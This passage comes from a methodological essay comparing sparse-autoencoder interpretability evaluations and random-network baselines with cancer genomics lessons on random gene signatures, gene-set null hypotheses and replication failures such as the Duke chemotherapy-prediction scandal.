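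These figures probably exaggerate how often labels coincide in general. Many of the labels concern singular and plural words because the annotators were studying subject-verb agreement in models. The same label may also be correct for two latents in different layers if the network passes the information along. But shared labels make the claim that a model uses "the plural noun latent" ambiguous, and a detection score cannot reveal this, because each description may predict its own latent well.

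McCann proposes a stricter test. For two latents that often fire on the same texts, the test uses one text that activates only the first and another that activates only the second. A judge reads the first latent's description and must pick the text that activates that latent. If the description is "plural nouns" and fits both latents equally well, the judge will be right only half the time. McCann has not yet tried this with language models.

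A description can also be too narrow if it fits only the strongest activations. Suppose a latent fires on the names of all capital cities but most strongly on "Paris". Its top ten examples may all mention Paris, and a description based on them would miss the other capitals. Golimblevskaia and colleagues therefore sample 100 examples from 20 ranges of activation strength. This can create the opposite problem, since *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) cites evidence that more context can make descriptions vaguer.

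Another check is to write new texts that fit the description, as Shafran and colleagues did for groups of neurons. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) found eight latents with explanation scores above 0.9 that fired on none of the new texts. Three of the eight may have failed to fire because the relevant words came right at the start. The paper also found latents that responded to at least 80% of the new texts and seemed easy to interpret but had explanation scores of 0.6 or less, so a low score doesn't prove that a latent is meaningless.

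Even a description that predicts every activation does not explain how the latent affects the model's output. Liu and Deng looked for latents whose directions raise the probability of closely related words, such as "freezer" and "frozen". In 88% to 100% of pairs, switching off one of these latents changed the score of its top word more than switching off a comparison latent did. But only about a quarter of the latents in two Gemma models met their criteria for a clear effect on particular words.

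### Sparse autoencoders on models of cells

Some researchers now train sparse autoencoders on neural networks that model gene expression and use enrichment analysis to name the latents. *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?* (Schuster, 2024) did this for a model of human bone marrow cells. For each latent, the procedure compared predicted gene expression between cells with high activation and cells with zero activation, then recorded every GO term with a p-value below 0.01. About 82% of the 5,318 active latents received at least one term. The average was 95 terms per latent, and some broad terms appeared on more than 2,500 latents.

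The analysis covered at least 2,499 terms. If the p-values were uncorrected, chance alone could account for about 25 terms per latent. Schuster also acknowledges that the Gene Ontology favours well-studied genes.

*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) studied two larger models, Geneformer and scGPT, each trained on at least 30 million cells. Both treat a cell roughly as a text whose tokens are genes. Kendiukhov ran 2,000 leukaemia cells through Geneformer, which gave about four million activations per layer. He then trained a top-k autoencoder on each of the model's 18 layers. Each autoencoder had 4,608 latents, with 32 active per token. A similar analysis of scGPT used 3,000 cells from immune tissue, kidney and lung.

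To name a latent, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes with the highest average activation and tested them against five databases, using Fisher's exact test with a Benjamini-Hochberg correction. In Geneformer, 52% of the 82,525 active latents received at least one label, compared with 31% of the 24,527 in scGPT. One latent's top genes were involved in cell division and another's in DNA repair.

The labels show that many latents group genes with related functions. But such genes often rise and fall together in the input data, so simpler methods that group co-expressed genes would also produce many labels. A suitable background would contain only the genes that appear in the cells under study. Running the same test on random sets of 20 of these genes would show how many labels arise by chance.

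Kendiukhov also reports that 99.8% of Geneformer's latents are invisible to singular value decomposition, where "invisible" means that a latent's direction was not close to any one of the 50 largest components. A latent that was an equal mixture of three components would count as invisible, even though those three together would describe it perfectly. Kendiukhov also claims that the model packs at least 82,525 concepts into 1,152 dimensions, but this total includes latents from all 18 layers. Each layer has about four latents per dimension because Kendiukhov chose that ratio.

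Almost half of Geneformer's latents had no label. More than 95% of these shared a module with labelled latents, which might suggest related functions. Biologists call this reasoning guilt by association. Gillis and Pavlidis (2012), in *"Guilt by Association" Is the Exception Rather Than the Rule*, found that functional information in gene networks usually comes from a few connections that reveal little about the rest. Kendiukhov is also cautious about this inference, because each layer had only 6 to 12 modules and nearly every latent belonged to one.

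### Labels and gene regulation

A model that represents which genes work together may not represent which genes regulate others. Kendiukhov tested whether Geneformer represents regulation, using published data from cells in which experimenters had turned down one gene at a time. The test covered 100 genes, with 20 cells for each. Of these genes, 48 produce transcription factors, proteins that control the activity of other genes. If Geneformer represents regulation, turning down a transcription factor should change latents whose top genes include that factor's known targets.

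Turning down a gene changed at least one latent in 92 of the 100 cases. But the latents that changed matched the known targets for only 3 of the 48 transcription factors, or 6%, far below the 30% that Kendiukhov had set as the criterion for success. If each factor had a 5% chance of passing by luck, we would expect two or three to pass.

The leukaemia cells might have been too uniform, so Kendiukhov trained another autoencoder on a mixture of these cells and cells from other tissues. Five of the 48 factors passed, but they included none of the original three, which suggests that chance played a large part. Kendiukhov concludes that the limitation lies in Geneformer, not in the autoencoder. But the second autoencoder had the same design and size as the first, so the comparison mainly rules out the choice of training cells as the cause. The database of known targets is also incomplete, and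 on average only 2.5 latents responded to each gene. The test could therefore have missed regulatory knowledge, but the labels provide no evidence of it.

Kendiukhov also switched off 50 latents with many labels in one layer of Geneformer. The typical latent affected the model's output for genes in its labelled category 2.4 times as much as for other genes. The labelling procedure may explain some of this difference, because each latent's label comes from the genes on which it is most active. In scGPT the typical ratio was about 1, but that test used the same placeholder value for every gene's expression.

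Choosing latents by their labels also introduces bias. Earlier work had traced the effects of only 30 latents per layer, chosen from those with the most annotations. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, traced all 4,065 sufficiently active latents in one layer. Of the 20 with the most connections to later layers, eight had no label, so a study limited to labelled latents would have missed them. Kendiukhov compares this bias to biologists' tendency to study well-known genes. Since 46% of all the latents had no label, eight out of 20 is roughly what we would expect by chance, which suggests that labels are a poor guide to which latents matter most in the model.

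Language models can introduce the same bias. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) uses a language model to reject latents that have vague labels or seem to mix unrelated meanings. This should improve the remaining descriptions, but it also removes latents whose role is hard to describe.

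## Random gene signatures and random networks as comparisons

Cancer researchers often use a gene signature to argue that a process they studied in mice or cultured cells also matters in patients. They find genes whose activity changes with the process, then show that patients with high activity of those genes die sooner. The argument fails if irrelevant sets of genes also predict survival. *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome* (Venet, Dumont and Detours, 2011) found that most random sets of genes predict survival in breast cancer. Interpretability researchers have since run similar checks with random networks and random directions.

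### Laughter, defeated mice and breast cancer

Venet and colleagues used tumour measurements from 295 patients of the Netherlands Cancer Institute, 79 of whom died during the study. They summarised each signature's genes by their first principal component, split the patients at its median, and compared survival between the two halves.

"Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome" begins by showing that three signatures with no plausible connection to cancer predicted breast cancer survival. One came from the blood cells of people who had laughed after a meal, one distinguished skin cells by where on the body they had grown, and one came from the brains of mice that had lost fights with other mice.

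Venet and colleagues next tested 1,890 signatures from a public database that covers all of biomedicine. About 67% had a p-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected by chance. When they replaced each signature with the same number of randomly chosen genes, the share rose to 77%, and 30% of the random sets had a p-value below 0.00001.

Published breast cancer signatures might still do better than random genes, so Venet and colleagues compared 47 of them with 1,000 random sets each. They confirmed that 42 of the 47 predicted survival. But 11 did worse than the median random set of the same size, and only 18 did better than 95% of their random sets. (The abstract says that 28 were no better than random, although 18 successes leave 29.)

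More than 90% of the random sets with over 100 genes were significant, as were all 1,000 random sets at each of the two largest sizes, 714 and 1,345 genes. Even a single random gene had a 26% chance of a p-value below 0.05.

### Why random genes predict survival

Doctors have known for decades that patients with fast-growing breast tumours tend to do worse. To measure growth, Venet and colleagues started with PCNA, a protein that cells need to copy their DNA before they divide. In data from 36 healthy tissues, they found the 131 genes whose activity followed PCNA most closely, and used the median activity of these genes as an index of proliferation. In the tumours, 58% of measured genes correlated significantly with this index.

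A set of genes can therefore measure proliferation well even if each gene measures it badly. Suppose every gene has a correlation *r* with proliferation and the genes have nothing else in common. The average of *n* genes then has a correlation with proliferation of

r√n / √(1 + (n − 1)r²)

If *r* is 0.2, the correlation is 0.54 for 10 genes and 0.90 for 100. Some real genes become less active as proliferation rises, but the first principal component can give them negative weights, so they don't cancel out the others.

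Venet and colleagues then used linear regression to remove the part of each gene's expression that the index could predict. Most of the 47 published signatures lost nearly all of their connection with survival, though a few kept a strong one. To check that the adjustment hadn't weakened these connections just by damaging the data, they repeated it with the index shuffled among patients. Adjusting for the shuffled index had no effect on the predictions. Before the adjustment, a signature's correlation with the index accounted for about 90% of the differences in how strongly the signatures predicted survival.

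Some researchers had tried to rule out proliferation as an explanation by deleting known cell-division genes from their signatures. When Venet and colleagues did this with a signature of embryonic stem cells, the remaining genes were still much more correlated with the proliferation index than genes in general. This is because the expression of many genes that play no part in cell division rises and falls with it.

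Venet and colleagues stress that none of this shows that proliferation causes the deaths. It may be a confounder or a step between cause and effect. If a stem-cell process kills patients by making tumours grow faster, adjusting for proliferation will hide a real cause. The adjustment shows whether a signature contains information beyond proliferation, but not whether the process behind the signature matters.

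### Later replies

In *Prognostic signatures in breast cancer*, Ng, Weigelt and colleagues (2012) accepted the result and distinguished two uses of a signature. A doctor can use any signature that predicts well to decide which patients need more treatment, whatever its genes do, but a biologist can't infer what drives the disease from how well a signature predicts.

*A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer* is more critical, noting that the three unrelated signatures predicted only modest differences, with death rates 1.8 to 2.4 times as high in one group as in the other. Venet and colleagues also counted a signature as successful whichever group did worse, whereas a biological theory usually predicts the direction. According to the paper, requiring the right direction would halve the number of chance successes, and halve it again for signatures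 that combine genes with raised and lowered expression. Even halving the 77% of random sets twice would leave about 19%, which is far too many.

The same paper objects that Venet and colleagues tested the three signatures on only one group of patients. It reports using an algorithm to tune signatures that predicted a more than twentyfold difference in one group and nothing in others. That failure is a form of double dipping. But nobody tuned the random sets, and a set that measures proliferation should predict outcome in any group where proliferation is related to outcome. Venet and colleagues also repeated their main comparisons on a second group of nearly 400 patients. In that group, about half of the database signatures predicted outcome, and only about 30% of the published ones did better than 95% of random sets.

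*Significant random signatures reveals new biomarker for breast cancer* reports that, when judged by an empirical p-value, published signatures do better than random ones and most random signatures fail. If that p-value ranks a signature among random sets, most random sets have to fail by construction, so their failure isn't evidence against Venet and colleagues, who recommended this kind of test.

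*Association between expression of random gene sets and survival* found the same problem in several types of cancer, not only breast cancer, and suggests that subtypes may explain it. If patients with one subtype live longer and thousands of genes differ in expression between the subtypes, almost any large set of genes will separate the subtypes and therefore be associated with survival. *Removing the association of random gene sets and survival time in cancers* proposes a way to correct for this effect.

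### Two questions about a set of genes

The p-value for the laughter signature correctly indicated that its genes carry information about survival, but it would be a mistake to take it as evidence that they are related to survival more often than other genes. *Analyzing gene expression data in terms of gene sets* (Goeman and Bühlmann, 2007) had already distinguished the two null hypotheses involved. The self-contained null hypothesis is that no gene in the set is related to the outcome. The competitive null hypothesis is that the genes in the set are related to the outcome no more often than other genes.

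Suppose 3,000 of 10,000 genes differ between tumours and healthy tissue, and a set of 100 genes contains 30 of them. The self-contained null hypothesis, that no gene in the set differs, is false, but the competitive null hypothesis, that genes in the set differ no more often than other genes, is true because the rate is 30% in both groups. Researchers who infer a mechanism from a signature need to reject the competitive hypothesis, but the usual survival analysis tests only the self-contained one.

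Goeman and Bühlmann nevertheless recommend self-contained tests, mainly because competitive tests usually treat genes as independent draws, as the enrichment test does. The resulting p-value describes what would happen if someone measured new genes in the same patients, but biologists want to know what would happen with new patients. Such a test can produce a tiny p-value even from a single pair of samples.

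The assumption of independence also causes many false positives. Goeman and Bühlmann simulated 10,000 genes in two groups of ten people, with no real differences between the groups, and divided the genes into sets of 100. When genes in the same set had a correlation of 0.5, the enrichment test flagged 12% of the sets at a threshold of 0.05. At a threshold of 0.001, it flagged 4.9%, which is 49 times the expected rate.

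They concede that a self-contained test may be uninteresting when a large share of genes differ, as in breast cancer survival. Comparing a signature with random sets is a more useful test, but it has a related weakness. Genes in a real signature are often correlated for reasons specific to that signature, while randomly chosen genes have mostly proliferation in common. The two kinds of set therefore differ in more than their relevance to cancer. Shuffling survival times among patients would preserve the correlations, but it would only test whether any gene is related to survival, which is already known.

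### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Interpretability researchers can similarly test whether a latent's automated explanation predicts its activations better than guessing, or better than explanations of latents from an untrained network predict theirs. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) made the second comparison in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. Neither paper draws the parallel with random gene sets, which is based on the logic of the two tests.

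Heap and colleagues trained top-k autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on those of random versions of each model. In one version, they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained ones. In another, they kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the input, and randomised the rest. They also used the weights each model had before training.

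As a control, they gave each token in the trained model a new random embedding every time it occurred, so that two occurrences of the same word had unrelated embeddings. A language model then described 100 latents from each autoencoder and judged which highlighted tokens fitted the descriptions. In many settings, trained and random networks scored similarly, while the control scored close to chance. Reconstruction quality was often similar too.

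The random networks resembled the trained ones more closely when their weights had the same typical size. The initial weights from before training, which were on a different scale, gave somewhat different results. A researcher who compares a trained network only with its initial state may therefore be measuring the scale of the weights as well as what the network learned.

Explanation scores also failed to reveal a bad autoencoder. Heap and colleagues trained an autoencoder on the 1-billion-parameter model, giving it only twice as many latents as the layer had dimensions, with four active per token. It reconstructed the activations much less accurately than their standard autoencoders, but its latents had similar explanation scores.

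### Why a random network has interpretable latents

A random network still receives meaningful text. It produces similar activations each time the word "tasks" appears, so an autoencoder can learn a latent that fires on "tasks", and a language model can easily describe that latent. The description is correct, but the network did not need any training for this latent to exist.

Random weights can also preserve sparse structure. Suppose the inputs are sums of a few directions out of many, written x = Dz, where most entries of *z* are zero. A layer with random weights W turns this into

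Wx = (WD)z

The output is again a sum of a few directions, with the same list of active ones. In simulations by Heap and colleagues, passing data through a small random network with a nonlinear step even made the data look sparser. They do not determine how much of the result in language models each effect explains.

The latents in trained and random networks did differ in one respect. For each latent, Heap and colleagues measured how its activation was spread over different tokens in its strongest examples, using the entropy

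H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the activation that falls on token *i*. (Other logarithms only change the unit.) The entropy is 0 if the latent fires on a single token and 3 if its activation is spread evenly over eight. In random networks the entropy tended to be low at every layer. In trained networks it rose in later layers, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract ideas. The sample from random networks includes latents for "small", "tasks" and "trainers". One from the trained model responds to phrases about economic development.

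Some latents in the trained model had both high entropy and a good explanation, while the random models had no such latents. The averages hid this difference, since a minority of more interesting latents will hardly change the average score if most latents in a trained network also respond to single words. Comparing latents with similar entropy would be a better test, much as Venet and colleagues compared signatures after adjusting for proliferation. Heap and colleagues say that their results don't show that autoencoders miss what trained models have learned.

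Two earlier studies, which Heap and colleagues discuss, found clearer differences between trained and random networks. In 2023, Trenton Bricken and colleagues reported that explanation scores distinguished trained single-layer networks from random ones. Heap and colleagues also found that small random models scored relatively low, but the gap between trained and random models narrowed as the models grew. In 2024, Adam Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from a random one.

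Heap and colleagues suggest that chess differs from language because useful concepts in chess need not be sparse in the input. A word such as "serendipitous" is rare and has its own meaning, so a latent that detects the word also seems to detect a concept. A knight fork, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once, depends on where several pieces stand, so a network has to combine information from more than one move to represent it. This suggests that researchers should test autoencoders on concepts that can't be identified from individual tokens.

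### Planted features

A random network shows how high a score can be without learning, but researchers need data with known features to measure how many of them an autoencoder finds. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 active at a time. They tested four types of autoencoder and gave each the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity.

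When all 3,200 features were equally common, the top-k autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK is similar but shares its quota of active latents across many tokens. It recovered only three features, if a match requires a cosine similarity above 0.8 between the latent's direction and the feature's. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) Two other popular designs, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, also recovered almost none. Yet these three designs explained about 67% of the variance, which many researchers would consider fairly good.

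Some features are far more common than others in real text, so Korznikov and colleagues also ran a heavy-tailed version in which the most common features appeared in about one sample in 16 and the least common in about one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. Top-k recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common.

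The uneven frequencies help explain how an autoencoder can do well on one measure and badly on the other. In the distribution Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all feature activations. An autoencoder that represents only those features can explain much of the variance, and it can approximate the others by combining latents. Researchers looking for a rare feature, such as one for deception, therefore can't use reconstruction quality to judge whether the dictionary contains it.

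The artificial features were independent of one another, unlike those in language. Top-k also recovered features best on a benchmark with more realistic correlations. But its lead may not carry over to language models. Korznikov and colleagues next tried random baselines on those models, and Top-k was no easier to distinguish from them.

### Partly frozen autoencoders

These baselines keep the trained language model and randomise part of the autoencoder instead. Korznikov and colleagues trained some autoencoders whose latents had fixed random directions. In others, the encoder had fixed random weights, so training could adjust only the thresholds and the decoder. In a looser variant, the directions started at random and could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its initial direction.

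According to the paper's summary, the baselines match fully trained autoencoders, scoring 0.87 versus 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 versus 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 versus 0.72 on editing. The interpretability score is the accuracy of automated explanations in a detection test. Probing measures how well the best single latent predicts a property such as sentiment. Editing tests whether swapping latents can change one fact without changing others, for example by making the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French.

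These pairs do not all come from the same baseline. The figures below are for BatchTopK at the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three training runs:

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Fixed random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Fixed random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

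The probing score of 0.69 comes from fixed directions, and the editing score of 0.73 from directions that could change. No single baseline matched the trained autoencoder on every measure.

The editing score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. Fixed random directions scored 0.55, so they hardly worked. In the other two layers that Korznikov and colleagues tested, even the fully trained autoencoders scored 0.51 to 0.53, so the test could hardly have distinguished them from random baselines.

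### How far a limited direction can move

A cosine similarity of 0.8 sounds restrictive, but it allows a direction to turn by about 37 degrees. At the limit, the new direction is

0.8 × (starting direction) + 0.6 × (any perpendicular direction)

Training can choose the perpendicular part freely. The activations have 2,304 dimensions, so a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.02 with any given feature. Training can raise the latent's similarity to about 0.6, which is far above chance but short of exact alignment. The close match in editing is therefore weak evidence that random directions are good enough.

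Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has practically no chance of lying within the permitted range of any starting direction, so the latents can't represent the feature exactly. They can still learn a lot about it, though. A stricter limit supports the argument better, because the editing score was still 0.68 when latents had to keep a similarity of at least 0.95 to their starting directions. But even under that limit, a latent can reach a similarity of about 0.3 with a feature, and fixing the directions completely lowered the score to about 0.56.

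Interpretability and probing scores depend on when each latent fires, which the encoder determines. Both baselines with restricted directions have a freely trained encoder, so they don't randomise what these scores measure. In the baseline that does, which uses a fixed random encoder, only about 30% of latents had an interpretability score above 0.7, whereas the trained autoencoder averaged 0.90. The random encoder's probing score of 0.64 is closer to the trained autoencoder's, but guessing would give 0.5, and with 73,728 latents to choose from, one is likely to correlate with almost any property.

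Across three layers and two designs, the trained autoencoders were significantly better at reconstruction in all 30 comparisons, at probing in 21 and at editing in 20. With only three runs of each, a test can easily miss a real difference, so the remaining comparisons don't show that the scores are equal. The results show that a score of 0.7 on these tests is hard to interpret without a baseline. Korznikov and colleagues describe their paper as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

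### A p-value from random networks

Researchers can turn a comparison with random networks into a formal test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends repeating the whole analysis on *B* random versions of the network and calculating

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 random networks match the trained one, the p-value is 4/101, or about 0.04. The formula adds 1 to both numbers because, under the null hypothesis, the trained network is one more draw from the same distribution. Therefore, the p-value can never be zero.

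In the paper's opening example, Méloux and colleagues gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a version of BERT with random weights and averaged its activations over each sentence. Several principal components correlated with whether the review was positive, at an uncorrected threshold of 0.05. A correction for multiple tests would remove those correlations, but a probe trained on the random activations also predicted sentiment better than guessing, and that result would remain.

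They then applied their test to the trained BERT, using 1,000 sentences and 100 random networks. Probes on every layer predicted sentiment much better than guessing, but no layer was significantly better than the random networks. At a threshold of 0.05, that means five or more of the 100 random networks did at least as well. The gap between BERT and the random networks widened in later layers, so the result doesn't prove that BERT learned nothing about sentiment. Probes on random networks can predict sentiment because words such as "wonderful" and "boring" reveal much of it, and averages of random activations still contain information about which words occurred.

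For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers of BERT were significantly better than the random networks. Much of this information is available from the words themselves. The test measures what the trained layers add, so a layer can contain plenty of information about parts of speech and still fail it.

In a third experiment, Méloux and colleagues trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M. This time their random networks had random layers but kept the trained embeddings. Probes on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and this fell to about 38% by the last random layer. Probes on the trained layers explained more, and by the final layers the difference was about 25 times the standard deviation among the random networks. If the researchers had randomized the embeddings too, they would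 have credited the layers with geographical information that was already in the embeddings.

### Explanations that fit equally well

A trained network may pass every comparison with random networks and still allow the incompatible explanations that most worry Méloux and colleagues. Their example is a network that copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two internal nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1.

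To find the circuit responsible for an output, a researcher might switch off parts of the network and keep the smallest part that still gives the right output. Node A alone is enough, and so is node B alone. Both explanations are perfectly accurate and equally simple, and A and B play identical roles in the network, so the researcher can't choose between them by collecting more data or preferring the simpler one. The researcher should report that either node is sufficient.

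Another experiment can reveal the full structure. If the researcher sets A to 1 when X is 0, the output becomes 1, which an explanation that involves only B can't predict. Setting B to 1 likewise rules out an explanation that involves only A, so only the explanation with both nodes remains. In a large network, researchers usually don't know in advance which interventions would distinguish between the possible explanations.

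Venet and colleagues faced a related problem, since stem cell and wound healing signatures may predict survival equally well through proliferation. But they could measure proliferation and remove its effect, whereas nodes A and B each perform the whole task, and there is no shared variable to adjust for.

### What each comparison rules out

Méloux and colleagues list several other null comparisons besides random weights, but their own experiments use only random weights. The comparisons answer different questions:

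| Comparison | What it keeps | What a better result rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The network and its activations | The link with the labels is due to chance |
| Random directions | The activations and the labels | Almost any direction would do as well |
| Rotated activations | Distances and angles between activations | Neurons are no better than arbitrary axes |
| Random layers, trained embeddings | The text, the architecture and the embeddings | The embeddings already explain the result |
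| Random weights throughout | The text and the architecture | Text and architecture alone explain the result |
| Partly frozen autoencoder | The trained network | The score does not depend on the frozen part |

Shuffled labels are the easiest comparison to pass. In the breast cancer data, the laughter signature and most randomly chosen sets of genes would pass it. In interpretability, a probe on a random network can pass it too.

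Random gene sets correspond most closely to random directions or randomly chosen latents, because in each case only the component changes while the data and labels stay the same. Bolukbasi and colleagues used random directions as a comparison in their study of BERT. The random components should match the real one in any property that affects the score. Venet and colleagues matched the number of genes, because larger sets predict better. For latents, the obvious property to match is how often they fire.

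A rotation is useful only for claims about particular axes. Suppose a linear probe gives each activation *x* the score w·x. After a rotation R, a probe with the weights Rw gives the rotated activations the same scores, because

(Rw)·(Rx) = w·x

A rotation can't change a probe's accuracy, so checking that it stays the same tests nothing. In theory, a sparse autoencoder can also learn the same latents in rotated form. But if individual neurons have clear meanings, a rotation should make those meanings much less clear.

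Comparison with a randomly weighted network comes closest to measuring what the network learned, but it is too strict for some purposes. Someone who wants to monitor a model for a topic doesn't care whether the trained layers or the embeddings supply the information, just as a doctor can use a signature that only measures proliferation. The comparison can also be too lenient. A trained network has much structure that a random one lacks, so a component can do better than its random counterparts without being the feature the researcher named.

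One remedy is to choose a comparison that removes only the disputed part. To test whether a latent detects deception and not merely role-play, a researcher can compare it with role-play latents from the same network. To test whether a layer computes something, the researcher can randomise that layer alone. As with shuffled labels, they need to repeat the whole search on whichever comparison they choose.

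## Replication of gene lists, learned features and circuits

A component that beats its null comparisons in one study may not appear in the next. Cancer researchers have seen replication fail in three ways, and each calls for a different response. Researchers may be unable to reproduce a published result from the same data. They may reproduce it but select different genes when they measure new patients. The selected genes may also change while the predictions based on them stay much the same.

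### Rerunning a published analysis

In *Repeatability of published microarray gene expression analyses* (2009), Ioannidis, Allison and colleagues tried to reproduce one table or figure from each of 18 articles that *Nature Genetics* had published in 2005 and 2006. Two teams of analysts worked independently. They reproduced two of the results fully and six in part or with discrepancies. They could not reproduce the other ten, mainly because the data were unavailable.

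A failed rerun can leave errors hidden for years, though it does not show that the result is wrong. In 2006, Anil Potti and colleagues at Duke University published a method for predicting which chemotherapy drugs would help a patient. They started from a public panel of tumour cell lines that other scientists had tested against many drugs. For each drug, they picked the most sensitive and most resistant lines, found the genes whose activity differed most between the two groups, and used those genes to classify patients' tumours.

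Baggerly and Coombes, two statisticians at MD Anderson Cancer Center whose colleagues wanted to use the method, could not reproduce the results. In *Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines* (2009), they worked out what had happened by matching the published numbers and figures to the raw data. For the drug doxorubicin, Potti's team had reported 23 sensitive and 99 resistant patients. The study that supplied most of these data had 94 sensitive and 28 resistant patients, so someone had probably swapped the labels. Only 84 of the 122 test samples were distinct, and one appeared four times, once labeled sensitive and three times resistant. A corrected file still contained duplicates, and six samples were labeled both sensitive and resistant. For another drug, pemetrexed, the training labels were reversed, so doctors following the test would give the drug to the patients it was least likely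 to help.

The cisplatin signature had a different fault. Its gene list was off by one row, so it named each gene's neighbour in the table. After Baggerly and Coombes shifted the list back, 41 of its 45 entries matched the output of Duke's own software. The other four included the DNA repair genes ERCC1 and ERCC4, which the Duke researchers had highlighted because tumours can resist cisplatin by repairing their DNA. The software had selected none of the four, and the microarray did not measure two of them.

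Baggerly and Coombes first wrote to the Duke researchers in November 2006. Between February 2007 and April 2008, Duke began three clinical trials that used these tests to choose chemotherapy, and the trials had enrolled 127 patients by July 2010. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Evolution of Translational Omics* (2012), Duke suspended the breast cancer trial in late 2009 but restarted it a few months later. It ended the trials only in November 2010 and February 2011, after more than 30 statisticians and bioinformatics scientists had written to the head of the National Cancer Institute. Potti and his co-authors retracted the main papers. In the Department of Health and Human Services' *Findings of Research Misconduct* (2015), the Office of Research Integrity concluded that Potti had engaged in research misconduct.

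Duke's software and much of the raw data had been public, but Baggerly and Coombes had no record of which samples, labels and settings had produced each figure, so they had to work these out by trial and error.

Interpretability researchers who study open models can publish everything needed to repeat an analysis, but they can still make the same simple mistakes. For example, in one popular library the list of a model's layer outputs starts with the embeddings, so someone who forgets this will read the activations one layer too early. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the results will look reasonable. Running the code on a case with a known answer is a good way to catch such errors.

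### Why gene lists barely overlap

Even correct analyses gave different gene lists. Two early breast cancer studies published lists of 456 and 231 genes related to patients' outcomes, and only 17 genes were on both. The studies used different patients, microarrays and statistical methods, any of which might explain the difference.

Ein-Dor, Kela and colleagues (2005), in *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer*, removed these explanations by applying one method to one dataset, which covered 96 patients and 5,852 usable genes and recorded whether each patient's cancer had spread within five years. The original researchers, led by Laura van 't Veer, had built a classifier from the 70 genes most correlated with this outcome. Ein-Dor and colleagues repeated the selection on random samples of 77 patients, drawn with repeats to imitate new studies. On average, two of the resulting lists shared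 12.2 of their 70 genes. Two random lists would share fewer than one, so the selection was far from arbitrary, but most of each list still depended on which patients were sampled.

About 1,200 genes were related to the outcome, and many had similar correlations with it. The top genes had correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5, and with 77 patients the random error in each correlation was about 0.1. If one gene has a true correlation of 0.40 and another has 0.35, and their errors are independent, the weaker gene will rank higher in about 36% of studies. Four times as many patients would halve the error, but the weaker gene would still rank higher in 24% of studies. When 70 genes are chosen from thousands, many such reversals are inevitable.

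Ein-Dor and colleagues also found seven other sets of 70 genes that predicted the outcome as well as the top 70, including the genes ranked 701 to 770. They concluded that the top 70 should not be the main candidates for new drug targets. The claim of equal performance is less certain, because each test set had only 19 patients. If a classifier is right 70% of the time, its measured accuracy on 19 patients has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so real differences between the sets could easily go unnoticed.

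Michiels, Koscielny and Hill (2005), in *Prediction of cancer outcome with microarrays*, found similar instability when they reanalysed the seven largest studies of cancer prognosis. They randomly divided each study's patients into training and test sets many times, rather than relying on one division. In five of the seven studies, the signatures did not classify patients better than chance. Ioannidis (2005), in *Microarrays and molecular research*, wrote that the other two "barely beat horoscopes".

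That verdict may be too harsh on the technology. In all but one of the studies, the error rate fell as the number of training patients rose, which would not have happened if the genes had contained only noise. Still, the original papers made their predictions look better than they were. Ioannidis suggested that researchers may consciously or unconsciously pick the best-performing division of the patients, and recommended that completely independent teams check the results.

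Ein-Dor, Zuk and Domany (2006), in *Thousands of samples are needed to generate a robust gene list*, calculated that two breast cancer studies would each need several thousand patients for their gene lists to overlap by half. Kim (2009), in *Effects of sample size on robustness and prediction accuracy*, tested this by pooling eight datasets with 1,372 patients. Lists of the top 100 genes shared 1.3% of their genes when each list came from 100 patients, and 16.6% when each came from 600. The 16.6% overlap is probably higher than independent studies would show, because two random sets of 600 from this pool have about 260 patients in common.

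### Different genes, similar predictions

Kim also checked whether classifiers trained on different patients made the same predictions. Two classifiers agreed on 83% of test patients when each was trained on 100 patients, and on about 95% when each was trained on 300.

Lists with no genes in common can agree like this if their genes measure the same thing. In breast cancer, that is often proliferation, as Venet and colleagues showed with random gene sets. If proliferation is all the genes have in common, as in the earlier example, and each has a correlation *r* with it, the averages of two separate lists of *n* genes have a correlation of

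nr² / (1 + (n − 1)r²)

If *r* is 0.2 and each list has 70 genes, the correlation is 0.74, but a researcher who compared the lists by name would see complete disagreement.

Classifiers can agree with one another and still be inaccurate. Even with 500 training patients, the best of Kim's three methods had an average error rate of about 35%, so the classifiers agreed on many wrong predictions. As the number of patients grew, the predictions stabilised long before the gene lists did, but neither kind of stability could make up for information missing from the tumours' gene expression.

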